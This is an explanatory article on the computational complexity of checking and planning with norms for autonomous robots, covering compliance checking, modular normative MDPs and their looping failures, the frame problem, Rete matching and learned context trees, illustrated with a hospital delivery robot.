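If the hospital robot has 10 deliveries that it can make in any order, it has 3,628,800 possible rounds. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, study this kind of problem in companies. The processes they study consist of tasks that run in sequence, in any order or as alternatives, without loops. Each obligation, such as paying a restaurant bill before leaving, has a trigger, a deadline and a condition to achieve or maintain.

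Checking one completed round is easy. A program tests every obligation at each task, so 10 deliveries and 20 obligations take a few hundred tests. But deciding whether any round complies with all the obligations is NP-complete. Colombo Tosatto and his co-authors prove this by translating into it the classic problem of finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. In the hospital, norms such as "after the infectious diseases ward, do not go straight to the maternity ward" would be enough to create the same difficulty.

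Deciding whether every possible round complies is coNP-complete in general. But *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a polynomial method for obligations whose parts are single facts or their negations. An engineer can also check the norms one at a time, since all rounds comply if no round breaks any norm. A robot that plans its own deliveries faces the harder problem of finding a single compliant round. It can't treat the norms separately, because a round that satisfies one may break another.

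### Designing norms and planning with temporal logic

The hospital may want to design traffic rules if several robots share its corridors. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules, which they call social laws, in 1995. A useful social law restricts what the robots may do but still lets each of them reach its goals, provided that the others obey. They proved that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete. The hospital can design the law before the robots arrive, and each robot then only has to follow it.

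The hardest case here is planning with linear temporal logic, the language that Kasenberg and Scheutz use for norms such as "do not hand over until you have announced yourself". Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that deciding whether a policy for an MDP can satisfy such a formula with a given probability is complete for doubly exponential time. The time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially with the number of states in the MDP. Many short norms are therefore less of a problem than one long, intricate norm, because adding norms with small automata makes the number of states grow exponentially, but not doubly exponentially.

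### What does worst-case hardness mean for a particular robot?

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines problems from ethical theories based on outcomes, rules and virtues, finds most of them intractable, and concludes from this that perfect moral machines are impossible.

He introduces the subject with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient they like considers each one only once, but may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. Finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means judging more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. Norms can also combine badly, as the hospital's rules about quiet and medication do.

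Stenseke's conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". A hospital robot only needs to behave acceptably, and he recognises that designers can settle for less than optimal answers to get them faster. He also suggests that if human moral thinking has the same limits, ethical theories cannot reasonably require people to solve these problems either.

A hardness result means that, if P and NP differ, no method is fast on every possible input, however large or contrived. But a particular robot has a limited number of norms, and the situations it meets may all be easy. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues observe in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real business processes are usually simple enough for a computer to try every possibility, except in settings with little computing power. A small robot running on a battery could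 be one of those settings.

Good software also helps. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas turn the basic question of input/output logic into a single formula of polynomial size. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then answer the question, often without trying most of the combinations. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) uses the same approach and also covers sceptical reasoning about conflicts, which is harder. One of its examples is a legal dispute over the European Central Bank's bond buying, with nine norms and six input statements.

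However, these methods don't guarantee how long they will take. A solver that normally finishes in milliseconds may occasionally take minutes, which would be unacceptable in Stenseke's example of a self-driving ambulance. A robot that relies on such a solver needs a time limit and a safe fallback, such as stopping and calling a nurse. With defeasible logic, an engineer can work out the longest possible delay in advance.

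### Confining the exponential growth

Some hard problems have a quantity that accounts for all of the exponential growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in at most

f(k) × nᶜ

steps, where n is the size of the input, k is the chosen quantity (the parameter) and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow exponentially or even faster, but if k stays small, n can be large.

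The choice between conflicting norms is an example. If k of the robot's n norms are active and in conflict, and it can quickly test whether a group is compatible, it needs one pass through the full list and then at most 2ᵏ comparisons. A less careful program might instead examine every group of k norms in the full list, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. For any fixed k this is still a polynomial, but the power rises with k, so the method doesn't meet the definition. With 1,000 norms, the difference is enormous:

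| k | 2ᵏ × 1,000 | 1,000ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1 quadrillion |
| 10 | About 1 million | 10³⁰ |

At a million steps per second, the row for k = 5 means 0.03 seconds for one program and 32 years for the other.

The hospital's planning problem also has a suitable parameter, the number of norms that need a memory. Adding 1,000 norms that only add penalties would create no new states, but adding ten norms with two-valued memories could multiply the number of states by 1,024.

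The number of norms that can be active together is a promising parameter for a robot that stores thousands of them, because it may stay small as the full set grows. Whether it does depends on the norms and on where the robot works, so no algorithm can ensure it.

The results compare as follows:

| Problem | Formalism | Result | Meaning for a robot at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which duties apply when all the facts are known? | SLEEC rules with simple duties | One pass through the rules | It can check at every step |
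| Does a duty follow when some facts are unknown? | SLEEC rules | coNP-complete; polynomial for a restricted form | It needs a solver with a time limit, or defaults for missing facts |
| What follows from rules with exceptions and priorities? | Propositional defeasible logic | Linear time | It can handle thousands of rules with a predictable delay |
| Does an obligation follow? | Input/output logic | coNP-complete | A solver may be fast, but without a guarantee |
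| Does an obligation follow when norms conflict? | Input/output logic with constraints | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | It should limit the search to the norms in conflict |
| Did one completed run comply? | Process with triggers and deadlines | Polynomial time | It can check its own record as it works |
| Does any possible run comply? | Process with triggers and deadlines | NP-complete | Long plans with many interacting norms may take too long |
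| Do all possible runs comply? | Process with triggers and deadlines | coNP-complete; polynomial for obligations about single facts | Engineers can check before the robot starts work |
| Is there a useful social law? | Several agents with shared rules | NP-complete | None, if designers find the law in advance |
| Can a policy satisfy a temporal goal with a given probability? | Linear temporal logic in an MDP | Doubly exponential in the formula, polynomial in the number of states | It needs short formulas and a policy computed in advance |

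## How does planning with only the active norms work?

A robot may store hundreds of norms but have only two or three active in any one place. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, designed a planning method for this situation. It gives the robot many small models, called modular normative MDPs (MNMDPs), instead of one large one. Each module combines the robot's task with one norm or a group of norms that can be active together. The robot computes a policy for every module before it starts work. After that, it only has to find the module that matches the currently active norms and look up the action.

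### Building the modules

The method starts from the task MDP, which includes no norms. For the hospital robot, this is the model with 1,000 states, 6 actions and a reward for deliveries. A program then goes through every possible group of norms in the knowledge base, including groups of one, and takes these steps:

1. It checks whether there is at least one state in which all the norms in the group apply. If there is none, it skips the group.
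2. It drops any norm that conflicts with a higher-ranking norm in the group.
3. It adds the penalties of the remaining norms to the task reward.
4. It solves the resulting MDP, for example by value iteration, and stores the policy.

The reward in module i is

R_i(s, a, s′) = R₀(s, a, s′) + B_i(s, a, s′, N_i)

where R₀ is the task reward, N_i is the group of norms in the module, and B_i is their combined penalty, which is negative or zero. The formula gives the task and the norms equal weight, but a designer could choose other weights.

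The earlier corridor example, with its 2-point penalty for fast driving, needs four modules. The emergency norm is a permission with no penalty, but it outranks the speed limit.

| Active set | Norms left after conflicts | Value of driving fast | Value of driving slowly | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.89 | 9.45 | Fast |
| Speed limit | Speed limit | 7.82 | 9.09 | Slow |
| Emergency permission | Emergency permission | 9.89 | 9.45 | Fast |
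| Both | Emergency permission | 9.89 | 9.45 | Fast |

A norm that drops out of a module no longer affects the score. Suppose the duty to announce medication outranks the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. The module for both norms keeps only the duty to announce, so a loud announcement scores as well as a soft one, even though a considerate visitor would still lower their voice.

### Looking up an action

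When the robot is in the corridor and only the speed limit is active, it looks up the second row of the table and drives slowly. If an emergency begins, the active set changes and the robot switches to the last row. It calculates nothing new, and the task MDP doesn't need a feature that records emergencies.

In Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' algorithm, the robot uses the norms active in its current state, but in their explanation it also examines the most promising next states and fetches a module if one of them could activate a norm. Looking one step ahead is safer for a robot about to leave a lift, because the speed limit in the corridor outside can then affect its first move. In either case, the robot has to recognise which norms are active, and Krishnamoorthy later proposed a decision tree of context features for this.

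### How many modules does the robot need?

The method saves work only if few groups of norms overlap. The overlap order is the largest number of norms that can be active together. If it is two, the hospital's 20 norms need at most 211 modules, counting the task MDP as the module without norms. If it is three, they need at most 1,351. If all 20 norms can be active together, every possible group needs a module, for a total of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

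| Norms | Overlap order 2 | Overlap order 3 | All norms overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 821 | 10,701 | About 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

If a round of value iteration takes a hundredth of a second per module, it takes about 2 seconds for 211 modules, 14 seconds for 1,351, and nearly 3 hours for 1,048,576. A round for the full normative MDP with 20 two-valued statuses also takes nearly 3 hours, because it has as many states as 1,048,576 modules of 1,000 states each. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method produces the full normative MDP if all norms interact with one another.

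For an overlap order of k, the maximum number of modules grows like nᵏ, where n is the number of norms. Doubling the norms from 20 to 40 multiplies that maximum by about 4 when k is 2 and by about 8 when k is 3. Even when k is 3, a robot with 1,000 norms could need 166 million modules.

The real number may be much lower because norms tend to belong to particular places and tasks. Suppose each norm overlaps with at most d others. A module that contains a given norm can then include only a subset of those d norms, and there are 2ᵈ such subsets. Each norm therefore belongs to at most 2ᵈ modules, so n norms need at most n × 2ᵈ modules, plus the task MDP. This is an overestimate because it counts a module with three norms three times. With d = 3, 20 norms need at most 160 modules and 1,000 norms need at most 8,000. For a fixed d, the number of modules grows at most in proportion to the number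 of norms.

The number of task states also limits the number of modules. Norms that can overlap do so in at least one state. With an overlap order of k, at most k norms apply in any state, and these have at most 2ᵏ subsets. The hospital robot has 1,000 states, so at an overlap order of three it needs at most 8,000 modules, however many norms it stores.

The published algorithm doesn't take full advantage of this. It checks every subset of the norms to find the groups that overlap, so the search takes exponential time. With 40 norms, it makes 1.1 trillion checks, even if it ends up building only 821 modules. A better program would go through the states and list the norms that apply in each, or build larger groups from smaller ones, since three norms can overlap only if every pair of them does.

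### Tests on simulated roads and random norms

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated road network with four parallel highways, H1 to H4. Each state consists of the car's position and orientation, and the car earns its reward at the destination. They tried four combinations of norms:

| Norms | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Driving directions and speed limits | It drove fast until it reached H3, then slowed down |
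| The same, with a stop sign | It also obeyed the stop sign |
| The same, with a hospital emergency in every state | It drove fast and ignored the stop sign |
| Driving directions only | It drove towards H2, turned back and reached the destination along H3 |

In the last case, the car wasted time because the module for H3 did not include the direction norm on H2. The car set off as if it could use H2 in either direction and had to turn back. Krishnamoorthy's thesis shows the first three results but not this one.

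They then measured computing time on artificial problems. In each of 50 trials, they generated a task MDP with random transitions and few rewards, and added norms with randomly chosen state and action variables to avoid favouring their method with convenient examples. They solved the models with value iteration and with trust region policy optimization, which improves a policy directly in small steps.

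With both solvers, the time the modular method took grew roughly as the number of norms raised to the power of the overlap order, in line with the number of modules. The time the full normative MDP took grew exponentially up to 20 norms, the most that the computer used could handle with its 128 gigabytes of memory.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also compared the rewards that the policies earned. All of the policies earned less as the number of norms rose. For the two methods that take account of norms, they attribute the drop to longer routes. The policy that ignored norms did much worse than the others because of its penalties. The modular policy did somewhat worse than the full one, and Krishnamoorthy calls it "only slightly sub-optimal" in his thesis. But there is no full solution to compare it with beyond 20 norms, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap for the large norm sets that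 the method is meant for.

The random trials are good evidence about computing time at a given overlap order, but not about the overlap order in a real hospital, because the experimenters set it themselves. Real norms also cluster. A patient's room may activate norms about noise, privacy, hygiene and medication at once, while a storeroom activates hardly any. Random transitions also leave out the layout of a building. In a real corridor, a wrong turn can add many steps to the robot's route, and the robot may meet the same wrong turn on every delivery, so the loss of reward could be larger or smaller than in the trials. No one judged whether the resulting behaviour was acceptable.

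The baseline also matters, because the experiment compared the modules with a full model that includes every norm's own variables, but not with one that only adds penalties to states the robot already distinguishes.

### How can the robot get stuck?

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues suggest that the modular policy may have lost reward because the robot sometimes went in loops. Each module's policy plans the robot's whole route but penalizes violations of only that module's norms. When the active set changes, the robot switches to another module's policy, which may send it back.

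Suppose two parallel corridors, west and east, lead to the same ward. Patients are resting in the west corridor, and a norm against driving past them has a penalty of 3. In the east corridor, a norm against driving over the freshly mopped floor also has a penalty of 3. In one step, the robot can either drive on to the ward, where it earns 10 points for the delivery, or cross to the other corridor without penalty. The discount factor is 0.9.

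| Robot's position | Norms in the module | Drive on | Cross over |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | West norm | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| East | East norm | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| West or east | Both norms | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

In the west corridor, the robot plans to cross over and make the delivery from the east side without a penalty. Once it gets there, the east norm becomes active, the west norm lapses, and the robot plans to cross back for the same reason. It goes back and forth forever without delivering anything. With both norms in one module, the robot would drive on immediately and accept a penalty of 3.

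Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) analysed a closely related problem in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a task among several planners, called advisors, each of which scores the possible actions for its own part of the task. A central program adds up the scores and picks the action with the highest total. In the most common version, each advisor scores an action as if it could choose all the later actions itself.

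This can trap the robot in what Laroche and colleagues call an attractor. Suppose the robot can go to one of two goals, each worth 10 points, and the task ends when it reaches either. Going to a goal scores 10, but staying put scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because each advisor assumes the robot will go to that advisor's goal at the next step. The robot therefore stays where it is indefinitely. It may also keep moving within a group of such states without reaching a goal, much as the hospital robot moves between the two corridors.

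Laroche and colleagues prove that a low enough discount factor prevents attractors if the task has no randomness or negative rewards and the robot can undo every action. In the corridor example, a discount factor below 0.7 would end the loop, because crossing over would then score less than 7. But it would also make the robot short-sighted. At 0.6, a delivery ten steps away is worth only about 0.06 points, so almost any penalty on the way would outweigh it.

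Another remedy they propose is for each advisor to score actions by what the central program will actually do next. The hospital robot's west module would then have to account for the robot's behaviour in the east corridor, which depends on the east norm. This would avoid scores that wrongly assume a free passage, but it gives up some of the independence that let the modules need little computation.

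### Does the repair work?

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the robot checks whether it is repeating the same combination of state and action. If it detects a loop, it switches to a joint module that contains all the norms involved. They write that this guarantees the robot will not fall into the same loop again, because a single policy now covers the whole sequence of states.

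As described, the check for loops compares the current state and action with the next state and action. It would miss the loop in the two corridors, where these always differ because the robot alternates between west and east. To detect that loop, the robot would have to remember earlier steps as well. A repeated combination of state and action also doesn't prove that there is a loop. In the delivery example, a robot that drives slowly fails to reach the patient in one step half the time, and it is then right to try the same action again.

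The check may also miss detours like the one towards H2. The car's orientation is part of its state, so when the car drives back over the same stretch of road, it is in different states from before, and so it may waste time without repeating a combination.

Even when the robot detects a loop, the joint module it needs may not exist. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues describe this module as already computed, but their algorithm builds joint modules only for norms that apply together in at least one state. The resting norm applies only in the west corridor and the mopping norm only in the east, so the algorithm builds no joint module for them. The repair works if the norms in the loop also overlap somewhere, for example if the robot alternates between a place where one norm is active and a place where that norm and a second are both active. It fails in the simplest case, where two neighbouring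 places have different norms that never apply together.

The robot could fill this gap by computing the missing module when it detects the loop. The joint module has the same 1,000 states as the others, so 100 rounds of value iteration would take about a second. The robot would also have to follow the joint policy until it left the area. If it switched back to the west norm's module after one step, it might turn round again before reaching the ward.

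More corridors can require more repairs. If a third corridor has its own norm, the joint module for the west and east norms doesn't include it. The third corridor then looks free of penalties, and the robot may enter a new loop. The joint module may eventually have to include the norms of all the corridors. An engineer could avoid these repairs by combining the norms from the start.

### Would a single MDP do as well?

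A joint module for two norms takes as long to solve as one for twenty, as long as neither adds states. All the modules the algorithm builds have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and differ only in their rewards. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same research group, also notes that the smaller MDPs differ only in the parameters of their reward functions.

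This raises a serious objection to the method. If the robot can tell from the task state which norms are active, an engineer can add all the penalties to a single MDP, each in the states where its norm applies, and resolve conflicts state by state. The hospital robot would need one 1,000-state model instead of 211 such models. Its single policy would avoid the loops caused by switching between modules and could account for a norm in the next corridor before the robot got there.

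The objection applies to most of the traffic demonstration. Driving directions and speed limits depend only on the car's position, orientation and action. A single MDP with all the penalties would have included the direction norm on H2 from the start, and the car could have avoided the detour. Fagundes and colleagues had already used normative MDPs for the direction norms in their own traffic simulation. The stop sign may require one more feature to record whether the car has already stopped. The emergency holds in every state, so one additional MDP would cover it.

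Krishnamoorthy's thesis discusses this alternative through the earlier framework of Fagundes and his co-authors, which does all its reasoning about norms in advance and then keeps only the sanctions in the states. He objects that considering all norms at once takes too much computation, and that it is unrealistic to assume the norms never change. The first objection is weak for norms that add no states, because adding their penalties takes little time. The second is stronger for a robot that works for years, although recomputing one model of this size would not take long either.

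Modules have a clearer advantage when the planner must keep track of each norm's status. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues write that a module includes its norms in its state space, and in their random trials each norm has its own variables. Suppose each of the 20 norms has a two-valued status and at most two can be active at once. The task MDP has 1,000 states, each of the 20 one-norm modules has 2,000, and each of the 190 two-norm modules has 4,000. The total is 801,000 states, about 1/1,300 of the 1.05 billion in the full normative MDP.

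The published algorithm does not produce these modules, however, because it copies the states of the task MDP unchanged. An engineer would have to add the status variables and have the robot carry their values from one module to the next. Otherwise the robot might announce a delivery, switch modules when a nurse comes in, and have no record of the announcement.

Sanctions with lasting consequences raise the same difficulty. Krishnamoorthy's example is a reckless driver whom the police arrest and jail, which opens a new branch of the MDP. He writes that the modules take such consequences into account. But the algorithm also copies the transition probabilities unchanged, so the task MDP would already have to include the arrest and everything that could follow from it.

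### Facts that the task model leaves out

The best reply to the single-MDP objection is that many norms depend on facts outside the task state. A hospital emergency begins and ends independently of the robot's deliveries, so a single MDP would need an extra feature to record it. Ten such yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

The alternative is to keep these facts outside the model and prepare a separate policy for each context. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, argue for separate models when the context stays the same throughout a task. One of their examples is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender and device. Adding a visitor's age to every state would split the states into groups with no transitions between them, because a visitor's age group doesn't change during a visit.

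With 1,000 states and 8 fixed contexts, one large model would need a table of 8,000 × 8,000 = 64 million transition probabilities for one action, and at least 56 million of them would be zero. Eight separate tables, one per context, would have 8 million entries in total. If only the rewards differ between contexts, as in the published MNMDP algorithm, a single table with 1 million entries is enough. A program that stores only nonzero entries would avoid much of this waste even with one large model, so the advantage of smaller tables is less in practice than these totals suggest.

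Guo and colleagues calculate how much computation a robot saves by using a separate reward function for each norm. With |S| task states, |A| actions, |C| contexts and |N| norms, one round of planning takes up to (|S| × |C|)² × |A| steps if the context is part of the state. With one reward function per norm, it takes |N| × |S|² × |A|. For the hospital robot with ten yes-or-no facts and 20 norms, these come to about 6.3 trillion and 120 million steps. The lower figure doesn't include joint modules, because each norm has its own reward function and the robot follows either the one with the highest activation score or a weighted mixture.

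One test of this approach used a simulated waiter that learns from examples of good behaviour. The waiter crosses a room of 15 by 15 squares to reach the kitchen, and on the way it should serve guests who want something and avoid the others. Each additional guest multiplies the number of possible contexts but adds only one reward function. As the number of guests rose, the running time grew exponentially for three established learning methods but linearly for the new one.

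The saving depends on assuming that the context is independent of the task and that the robot's actions do not affect it. Guo and colleagues say that their method treats the context as something to observe, not to predict. The assumption is reasonable for the weather or a road accident, but less so for a waiter, because at a real party a guest who gets a drink stops wanting one.

Ignoring future changes can also lead to poor decisions when the robot can't influence the context. Suppose the robot is outside a patient's room while a nurse washes the patient. Entering now would earn 10 points for the delivery but bring a penalty of 20. Leaving the medicine at the nurses' station would earn 4 points. The module for the privacy norm treats the norm as permanently active, so waiting has a value of 0 and the robot goes to the nurses' station.

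But if there is a 50% chance at each step that the nurse will finish, the value V of waiting satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

which gives V ≈ 8.2. The robot should wait, and a planner would find this out only if its model included the chance that the norm will lapse.

Some existing models include such changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes hidden-mode MDPs, in which several modes share the same states and actions but have different transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent can't see when the mode changes. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) also lets an unobserved context change abruptly during a task, with probabilities that depend on the current context. The hospital robot's problem is easier if it can see whether there is an emergency or a nurse at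 work, since it then only has to predict how long the emergency or the nurse's work will last.

An engineer can therefore add the nurse's presence to the state, because it is worth waiting for her to finish, and this at most doubles the model to 2,000 states. Emergencies and night-time rules could stay outside the state, with a separate policy for each combination that occurs. Each policy should include all the norms in force anywhere in the hospital under that combination, not just those active where the robot is standing. A single plan would then cover both the west and east corridors, and the robot would deliver the medicine instead of going back and forth between them.

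## How does the robot find out which norms are active?

The hospital robot has to find out which norms are active before it can look up either a small module or a policy for the whole building. This seems to bring back the original problem, because the robot apparently has to examine every norm to pick out the relevant ones.

### The frame problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, the question of how a robot can use the relevant part of its knowledge without going through the rest. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with three imaginary robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. R1 pulls out the wagon and takes the bomb with it. R1D1 has to deduce the side effects of its actions, and it is still proving that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there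 are wheels when the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to ignore irrelevant side effects, and it is still listing thousands of them when its bomb goes off.

Dennett concludes that a robot needs to work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, "but not chosen by exhaustive consideration". A robot that goes through 1,000 norms before each step is rather like his R2D1, except that its list of norms is finite, whereas the side effects of an action are endless. At a million tests per second, the robot can test all 1,000 norms in a millisecond.

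The frame problem is more serious for the conditions attached to the norms. Dennett repeats a story by the computer scientist John McCarthy about a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a small boat. Someone suggests walking to a bridge, then taking a helicopter, and finally objects that the boat might leak. Nobody can rule out all such possibilities in advance. Similarly, a hospital can't list every circumstance in which a robot may be loud in a patient's room.

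In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons argue that the frame problem supports the view that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures what people ought to do. They add that people can master morality without such principles. If they are right, a robot that relies on a fixed list of activation conditions will sometimes activate the wrong norms, however quickly it searches the list, because some conditions will be missing.

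### Testing only what has changed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asks how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate when the robot starts to act. For norms with explicit conditions, a good answer is to re-evaluate the norms whose conditions mention something that has changed.

Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, describes an algorithm for finding which rules apply in production systems, programs made of if-then rules and a changing store of facts. A simple program compares every rule with every fact in each cycle, and Forgy reports that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on these comparisons. Rete turns the rules into a network of small tests before the program starts. The network then stores partial matches and processes only the facts that are added or deleted.

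Suppose the hospital robot has two norms:

- If you are at the door of a room and staff are washing the patient in that room, do not enter.
- If you are at the door of a room and carry medication for that room, announce yourself.

The network has one test for each of the three conditions, and both norms share the test for being at a door. Two more nodes, one per norm, check whether the two facts concern the same room.

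| Change | What the network does | Active norms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loads medication for room 12 | Stores this fact, since it has no matching location yet | None |
| The robot arrives at the door of room 12 | Finds the stored medication for the same room | Announce yourself |
| A nurse starts washing the patient in room 12 | Finds the stored location for the same room | Announce yourself; do not enter |
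| The nurse finishes | Deletes the match | Announce yourself |

When the nurse starts work, the program does not check the robot's load again. If the hospital had another 500 norms about meals and laundry, most would play no part in this change, because the new fact would fail their first test or never reach them.

According to Forgy's analysis, the time for each cycle grows at best with the logarithm of the number of rules. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and doubling the number of rules adds only 1. At worst, the time grows in proportion to the number of rules. This can happen when a change affects a condition that nearly all of them share, such as "The robot is on duty".

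Rules with several conditions can also use a lot of memory. With W facts and C conditions per rule, the number of stored matches can grow like W^C, which is 27 million for 300 facts and three conditions. The hospital can avoid most of this growth by writing norms whose conditions concern the same room or person, because the network then discards mismatched pairs early.

Forgy recommends the algorithm only if the facts change slowly, because stored matches are useless if most of the data are new in each cycle. The robot's load and the staff on duty change slowly enough, but the exact distance to each person in a corridor changes several times a second. An engineer could replace the exact distance with a fact such as "someone is within two metres", which changes only when a person crosses that boundary.

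*Normative Monitoring* (2011) translates norms into a production system to monitor what agents do. It covers both norms that regulate behaviour and norms that give an event its institutional meaning. For example, closing the curtain around a hospital bed might count as the start of a private examination. A rule of this kind would add the fact "private examination" to the store, and that fact would activate the privacy norm.

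### A tree of contexts

With Rete, someone has to write the conditions. Krishnamoorthy's thesis proposes learning them from examples and arranging them in a decision tree, which he calls a context tree. The robot starts at the root and tests one feature of the situation at each node. The result determines which branch it follows, and so which feature it tests next.

The features are logical formulas built from simple facts such as "this person is the owner" and "this person is talking". They can include an order of events or a time limit. For example, a conversation means that the owner talks and then the guest does, or the reverse. A combination of facts that occurs often enough in the stored scenarios becomes its own node, so the robot can test it once for all those scenarios.

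Krishnamoorthy's example is a robot in a home where the hallway may be on fire:

| Is the hallway on fire? | Next test | Active norm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The owner is in the hallway and approaching the fire | Protect the owner from harm |
| Yes | The owner is in the hallway but not approaching the fire | Put out the fire |
| Yes | The owner is not in the hallway | Put out the fire |
| No | The robot and the owner are both in the hallway | Accommodate the owner (presumably by making way) |
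| No | They are not both in the hallway | None |

The robot never needs more than three tests here. If there is no fire, it doesn't check whether the owner is approaching one.

Unlike an ordinary decision tree, this one stores norms at its intermediate nodes as well as at the ends of its branches. Suppose smoke hides the far end of the hallway and the robot cannot tell whether the owner is there. It already knows there is a fire, so it uses the norm stored at that node and starts to put the fire out. It can do the same if it runs out of time. This is better than having no answer, but the default ignores the owner when smoke may have trapped them. A cautious designer might store "look for the owner" at that node instead.

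The path through the tree also gives a simple explanation of the robot's choice: there was a fire, the owner was in the hallway, and the owner was moving towards it. Krishnamoorthy suggests recording these paths for designers and investigators.

### How the tree learns

The training data come from a survey that gives each norm a priority from 1 to 7 in each scenario. The tree has to predict all these priorities at once. At each node, the learning program tries the available features and picks the one that leaves the smallest total error

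L = Σ over scenarios i, Σ over norms j, of (y_ij − ȳ_j)²

where y_ij is the priority of norm j in scenario i, and ȳ_j is the average priority of that norm among the scenarios in the same group. An invented example with four scenarios and two norms shows how this works:

| Emergency? | Night? | Priority of keeping quiet | Priority of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 7 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 7 |
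| No | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| No | No | 5 | 1 |

Before any split, both norms have an average priority of 4, and the total error is 20 + 36 = 56. Splitting the scenarios by night and day reduces the error only to 52. Splitting them by whether there is an emergency reduces it to 4, because hurrying has the same priority throughout each group and the priorities for quiet differ from their group's average by only 1. The program therefore puts the emergency split at the root.

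The robot uses the predicted priorities to resolve conflicts, then compares each priority with a threshold to decide whether the norm is active. Suppose the threshold is 4.5. A robot that knows there is no emergency but doesn't know the time would get 6 for keeping quiet and 1 for hurrying, so it would keep quiet. A robot that doesn't know whether there is an emergency would get 4 for both norms and activate neither, although it should hurry in an emergency and keep quiet otherwise. An average over very different situations may not describe any of them, so norms stored near the root are less reliable than those further down.

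The tree learned from the survey first checks for danger. If there is little or none, it checks the robot's task and, if the task is cleaning, the number of people present. If there is danger, it checks the location. In private rooms it then checks for an emergency, and in hallways and on pavements it checks who is there, such as a child, an elderly person or a pet.

### How fast is the search?

Krishnamoorthy gives the search time as O(log n) for a tree with n nodes, so doubling the nodes adds about one test. This holds if the tree is balanced, with all its branches about equally long. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes and two branches at each test needs 9 tests. In the most lopsided tree of that size, the longest path has 511 tests. The learning program chooses features to reduce the error, so the tree it builds may not be balanced.

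The number of features also limits how many tests the robot needs. It has no reason to test the same yes-or-no feature twice on one path, so with 50 such features it needs at most 50 tests, however many scenarios the tree covers. The search is therefore fast enough even if the tree isn't perfectly balanced, provided the robot can evaluate each feature quickly.

Krishnamoorthy tested trees of varying balance against a table that lists the scenarios, using randomly generated scenarios. Less balanced trees took more time and memory, but all the trees did better than the table by orders of magnitude. The table is a weak baseline, since he says from the outset that searching through scenarios one by one is highly inefficient. A comparison with Rete, which also shares tests between rules, would have been more informative. The test measured only time and memory, not whether the tree picked the right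 norms.

### A fire on the stove

Krishnamoorthy also connected the tree to his modular planner in four household scenes built in the computer game Minecraft. In the main scene, a robot watches a kitchen when a fire starts on the stove and a child comes in. If the child goes to the window, the robot puts out the fire first. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child away, then comes back and puts out the fire because it sees that the stove is still burning. If there is no fire, the robot does nothing, even when the child walks up to the stove.

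The first two responses are sensible, and they show that the robot can return to a norm it has set aside. The last is more doubtful, since a stove can burn a child without being on fire. The robot's job was also easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because the game gave it direct information about which people and objects were present, and the program fixed the child's movements in advance. Krishnamoorthy also helped the learning process by specifying the robot's task and location as the two most important features.

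### Situations the robot has never met

A tree has no branch for a combination that never occurred in its examples. Suppose the examples show which norms apply when the robot's owner cooks in the kitchen, but none show a guest cooking there. Krishnamoorthy's method replaces the guest with the most similar person in the examples for that situation, here the owner, and continues down the tree.

He measures similarity with SimRank, which treats two things as similar if they occur together with similar things. The program draws a network that links people, places and activities whenever they appear in the same scenario. The similarity of two different items a and b is

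s(a, b) = C ÷ (|I(a)| × |I(b)|) × Σ s(x, y)

where I(a) and I(b) are the sets of items linked to a and b, the sum runs over every pair with x from I(a) and y from I(b), and C is a constant between 0 and 1. Any item has a similarity of 1 with itself. The program starts with 0 for all other pairs and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

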